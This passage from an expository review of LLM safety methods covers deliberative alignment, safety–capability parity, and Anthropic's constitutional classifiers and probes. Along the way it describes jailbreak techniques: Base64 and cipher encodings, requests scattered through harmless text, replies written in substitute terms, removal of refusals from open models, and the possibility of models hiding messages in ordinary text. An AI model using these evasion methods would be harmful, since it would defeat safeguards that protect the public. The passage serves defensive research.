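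The transfer was weaker in workflows where an approval created new obligations. The rate of violation-free completion there rose from 27.1% to 62.5%, so more than a third of attempts still involved violations. Adding the penalty after the model had learned the shortcuts reduced violations but did not eliminate them. All the tasks came from one generator and the model was small, so the results show that a rule can generalize in this way but give little indication of how often it will in commercial systems.

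### Training safety into the reasoning

Developers can avoid part of the problem by training the model to reason about safety. OpenAI introduced the best-known method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A capable reasoning model is given a request and the relevant safety policies, and writes a chain of thought that applies them, followed by an answer. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the requests, chains of thought and answers without showing it the policies, so it has to learn their content and when they apply, and trains it further with reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes this sequence and lists several later groups that built similar datasets for open models. In OpenAI's version the model can learn from its own output, while the open projects usually take examples from a stronger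 model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teacher models produced safer examples.

The method directly addresses the coverage gap by putting refusals in the same kind of text as the model's new abilities. It also gives the model the reason for a refusal.

General reasoning ability does not seem to be a substitute for training a model to reason about safety. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which do well on standard reasoning tests, and found them much less safe than models with that training.

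Later work mostly tries to get the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures to the structure of the reasoning and reports strong results from changing it with 1,000 examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the model towards refusal so that it generates its own safety reasoning, which keeps the data close to the way it already writes. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that imitating safety reasoning can harm other abilities and that reinforcement learning gives broader safety gains. *SAVeR²* combines the two approaches, with a short warm-up on safety reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check.

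Olmo 3 models became safer over a full training recipe that includes safety in the reasoning data. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages on SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, the model fine-tuned on reasoning to 8.9%, and the finished reasoning model to 7.6%. These rates are far below the 60% to 95% that Yong and Bach found, although the tests differ.

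The Instruct version did better still, at 3.0% after fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. Its last round of fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, came after its reasoning training. The two versions also differ in the rest of their data, and Latif and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Preference tuning then made both versions less safe, even though the Instruct version's preference data had the highest proportion of safety examples of any stage.

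## Safety–capability parity as a design principle

Developers repaired reasoning models by writing safety examples in the same form as the new ability. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had proposed a more general rule, safety–capability parity, which holds that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Wei and colleagues' argument is mainly about filters, separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. Running a second large model on every conversation is expensive, so a developer will prefer a small one. But a small model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request or reply written in it. Users can then send harmful requests in any form that the large model understands and the small one doesn't, and the number of such forms grows as models improve. People who label data may also be unable to read disguised text without help. A more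 capable model might even hide a message inside text that looks ordinary. Wei and colleagues offered this argument as an implication of their results and didn't test any filters.

### Understanding, coverage and testing

"Parity" can mean at least three things, and a developer can achieve one without the others. Parity of understanding means the safeguard can read every form of input that the model can. Parity of coverage means the safety data include harmful requests that use each of the model's abilities. Parity of testing means the developer extends the safety tests whenever a model gains an ability.

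A safeguard needs more than parity of understanding with the model, which is the condition drawn from the argument about filters. A model that relies on its own refusals has perfect parity, because the safeguard and the model are the same network, yet GPT-4 answered 11 of 32 harmful requests in Base64.

Safety training that covered every ability a model has would address that failure directly, but nobody can list every ability in advance. When Wei and colleagues asked models to invent ways to disguise text, Claude v1.3 came up with Base64 again, while GPT-4 produced Spanish with symbols in place of letters. A developer might have safety data in Spanish and safety data with symbols in place of letters, but none that combines the two.

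Testing parity is a weaker requirement, since tests find gaps without closing them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, argues that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards. A model may look safe only because it knows little, in which case its good results don't show whether the same safeguards would protect a more capable successor.

The article illustrates this with four models, all now long out of date, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge whose questions are harmless enough for models to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry part, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. Gemini's weaker knowledge of chemistry therefore gave it some protection that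 o1 could get only by refusing.

### An invented audit

A developer can estimate the share of harmful requests in a given form that a model would answer by combining the model's ability with its refusal rate. In a hypothetical audit, the developer sends the model harmless tasks and harmful requests in three forms. For each form, the developer multiplies the share of harmless tasks the model completes by the share of harmful requests it does not refuse, counting only the requests it understands.

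| Form of input | Harmless tasks completed | Understood harmful requests not refused | Estimated share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| An encoding | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| A harder encoding | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The harder encoding has the worst refusal rate of the three, and its estimate is low only because the model can seldom read it. A developer who looked only at the last column would work on the first encoding and leave the harder one for later. If a new model with the same refusal behaviour can read the harder encoding half the time, the estimate rises to 30%. If it can read it 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 54%. To keep the estimate at 3% when it reads 90%, the new model would have to refuse about 97% of the harmful requests it understands instead of 40%.

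The audit's estimates also illustrate the argument about filters. Suppose the developer adds a filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests it can read. The share of harmful plain-English requests answered falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If the filter can't read either encoding, the estimates for encoded requests stay at 24% and 54%.

The most important figure for the next model is also the hardest to measure. If the current model understands only 5% of requests in the harder encoding, it will understand about five out of 100 harmful requests, and the 60% would mean it answered three of those. Three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The developer would have to send about 2,000 requests to get 100 that the model understands. The audit also covers only the forms that someone thought to include.

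### What refusals hold back as models grow

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, used a similar product to measure the effect of a model's safeguards. They multiplied a model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP by the share of 283 dangerous biology questions that it answered. They calculated this product for each model as released and again after removing its refusals, either by fine-tuning it or by deleting the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. The safety gap is the difference between the two results.

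They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The released models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the models without safeguards answered up to 95%. The product of accuracy and the share of questions answered therefore stayed below 5% for most of the released models at every size, but it rose with size for the models without safeguards, so the safety gap widened. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's shorter account of the work, also reports it for chemistry.

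Most of the widening comes from knowledge. If every stripped model answered 95% of the questions, the product would still rise from about 52% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. These figures understate the growth, because WMDP questions have four options and a model that knows nothing would score about 25%. Accuracy above that baseline doubles, from 30 points to 60.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that refusal improves with scale just as ability does, because accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous questions answered stayed roughly constant across the released models. That would be encouraging for parity, but the evidence is thin. A rise in accuracy from 55% to 85% is offset if the share answered falls by only about a third, which on 283 questions could be a drop from 13 answers to eight or nine. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models, also answered many more of the dangerous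 questions than the others.

Even if refusal keeps pace, the wider gap still matters because a failure of the safeguards exposes more in a larger model. It matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, since users can run them on their own machines without any filter. That leaves only the safeguards inside the model, which proved easy to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering. They also note that accuracy on harmless questions may overstate how well a model answers dangerous ones.

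### Safety data generated from written rules

For models that run on a company's own servers, developers can add safeguards outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping to purify restricted chemicals is not.

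A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for every category in the rules. The system then translates them into other languages, paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. The researchers fine-tuned two classifiers on the results and a large set of harmless text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

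This is a practical way to approach parity of coverage, because each transformation applies to every harmful category and changing the rules produces new data. Training the chat model itself had worked less well. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model on successful attacks, and the safe behaviour did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. Broader data can help a chat model too, as Yong and Bach's 50 examples did for reasoning and Kumar and colleagues' staged training did for thinly covered kinds of harm.

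Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the system's first version, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants together spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a method that drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

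In a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and also adding the reply classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards.

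A later version used a larger list of permitted content and smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a test that included kinds of jailbreak absent from the classifiers' training data, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

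The study supports part of the case for parity of understanding. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones were consistently more robust, and the larger request classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input. More training data and more transformations also helped. But the gains were gradual, and there was no sign that protection fails once the classifier is smaller than the model it guards.

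### Reading the request and the reply together

Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found two weaknesses in checking requests and replies separately. Some attacks scattered a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text. Others had the model reply in substitute terms that meant nothing without the request, so a classifier that saw only the reply found nothing wrong. These methods also made the model less capable, by very different amounts, which limits their use.

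The team replaced two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, with a single classifier that reads both together. This improved robustness but took more compute, so they used a lightweight first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

The table compares the systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

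| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply checked separately | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Reply checked alongside the request | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Check of the model's own activations first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

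The fall in cost is large and well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain because breaches were so rare. The first system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, the second had two in 226,000 and the third had one in 198,000. If the first and third systems were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the third would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some trials. The third system withstood the paid testers, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

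### Having the model judge its own output

A developer can achieve parity of understanding without a second large model by using the protected model as its own judge. The simplest way is to prompt it for a verdict. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job with no examples, with 32 examples, or with reasoning before its verdict. The trained classifiers, based on the smaller and less capable Haiku, were more robust than any of the prompted versions, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run.

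A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed, takes less compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained one on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, it was almost as robust as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more robust than one about a third of that size. The probe adds almost no computation. On an open 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

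The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's gave better results than either alone. The last system in the table uses a probe to monitor every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and then combines the two scores. The team measured its 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

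A probe can use whatever the model has understood, so when a model learns to read a cipher, its probe should benefit too. The probe may still miss harm in the cipher, because it learns from labelled examples, as refusal does, and those examples can leave gaps. If it relied on the harm signal that Aziz and colleagues studied, it would probably share that signal's weakness in rare languages. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

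### Conflicting goals and false refusals

Parity alone does not address competing objectives. A safeguard with the same understanding and priorities as the models Bugaud tested would have allowed those models' surveillance designs.

A separate classifier avoids part of this problem because it isn't trained to be helpful. A user's demand for a cheerful opening phrase creates a conflict for a model that has to write the reply, but a classifier only has to score the text. The developer still has to trade safety against helpfulness when choosing the score at which to block a conversation. Anthropic's first version strongly favoured safety and blocked 44% of ordinary traffic. Better data improved both safety and helpfulness in later versions, though they still refused harmless chemistry questions more often than harmless questions in general.

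Some requests would remain difficult for a safeguard of any ability. Sharma and colleagues report that one of the two most successful strategies against their first system was to reword harmful questions to look like ordinary science. A student might ask the same question in the same words, so the developer has to decide how much to tell both the student and the attacker. A more capable safeguard can't make that decision easier.

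False refusals also add up. Anthropic's classifiers cover weapons of mass destruction, a small part of what a chatbot should refuse. If a company ran 20 such systems, one for each kind of harm, and each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of conversations, together they would wrongly block 1%. Full parity of coverage could therefore make a product noticeably worse even if each system worked well.

### When a weaker safeguard is enough

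The case for parity of understanding assumes that the safeguard has to read whatever the model reads, but a safeguard that checks replies only has to read what the model writes, which is often plain English even when the request is not. When requests were in Base64, GPT-4 gave most of its unsafe answers only if the reply was encoded too. A much weaker filter could have read the few it gave in ordinary text.

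Anthropic's results support this for replies in plain text. The reply classifier did better on kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons. First, a new disguise changes the request, but the reply may look much like those the reply classifier has seen, so the input is out-of-distribution only for the request classifier. Second, the unfamiliar jailbreaks tended to make the model less capable, and its garbled replies probably looked more suspicious. This second advantage should shrink as models improve, since stronger models lose less of their ability under jailbreaks.

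The exception is a disguised reply, which is why Cunningham and colleagues went back to reading requests and replies together. A safeguard can sometimes stop a disguise without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, whatever the code concealed. In the audit, such blocking would bring the harder encoding's estimate close to zero, but it would also reduce the share of harmless tasks completed in that form. Blocking an obscure cipher would affect few users, but blocking every language that a filter reads badly would cut off millions of people.

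Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the models in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem does not show that small filters fail on today's chatbots. They also raise an objection to parity itself, because a filter as powerful as the model would have to be aligned too. Anthropic's smaller classifiers reduce that problem because each has one narrow task and a developer can count its mistakes directly. A filter able to judge every request that a frontier model understands would be much harder to check.
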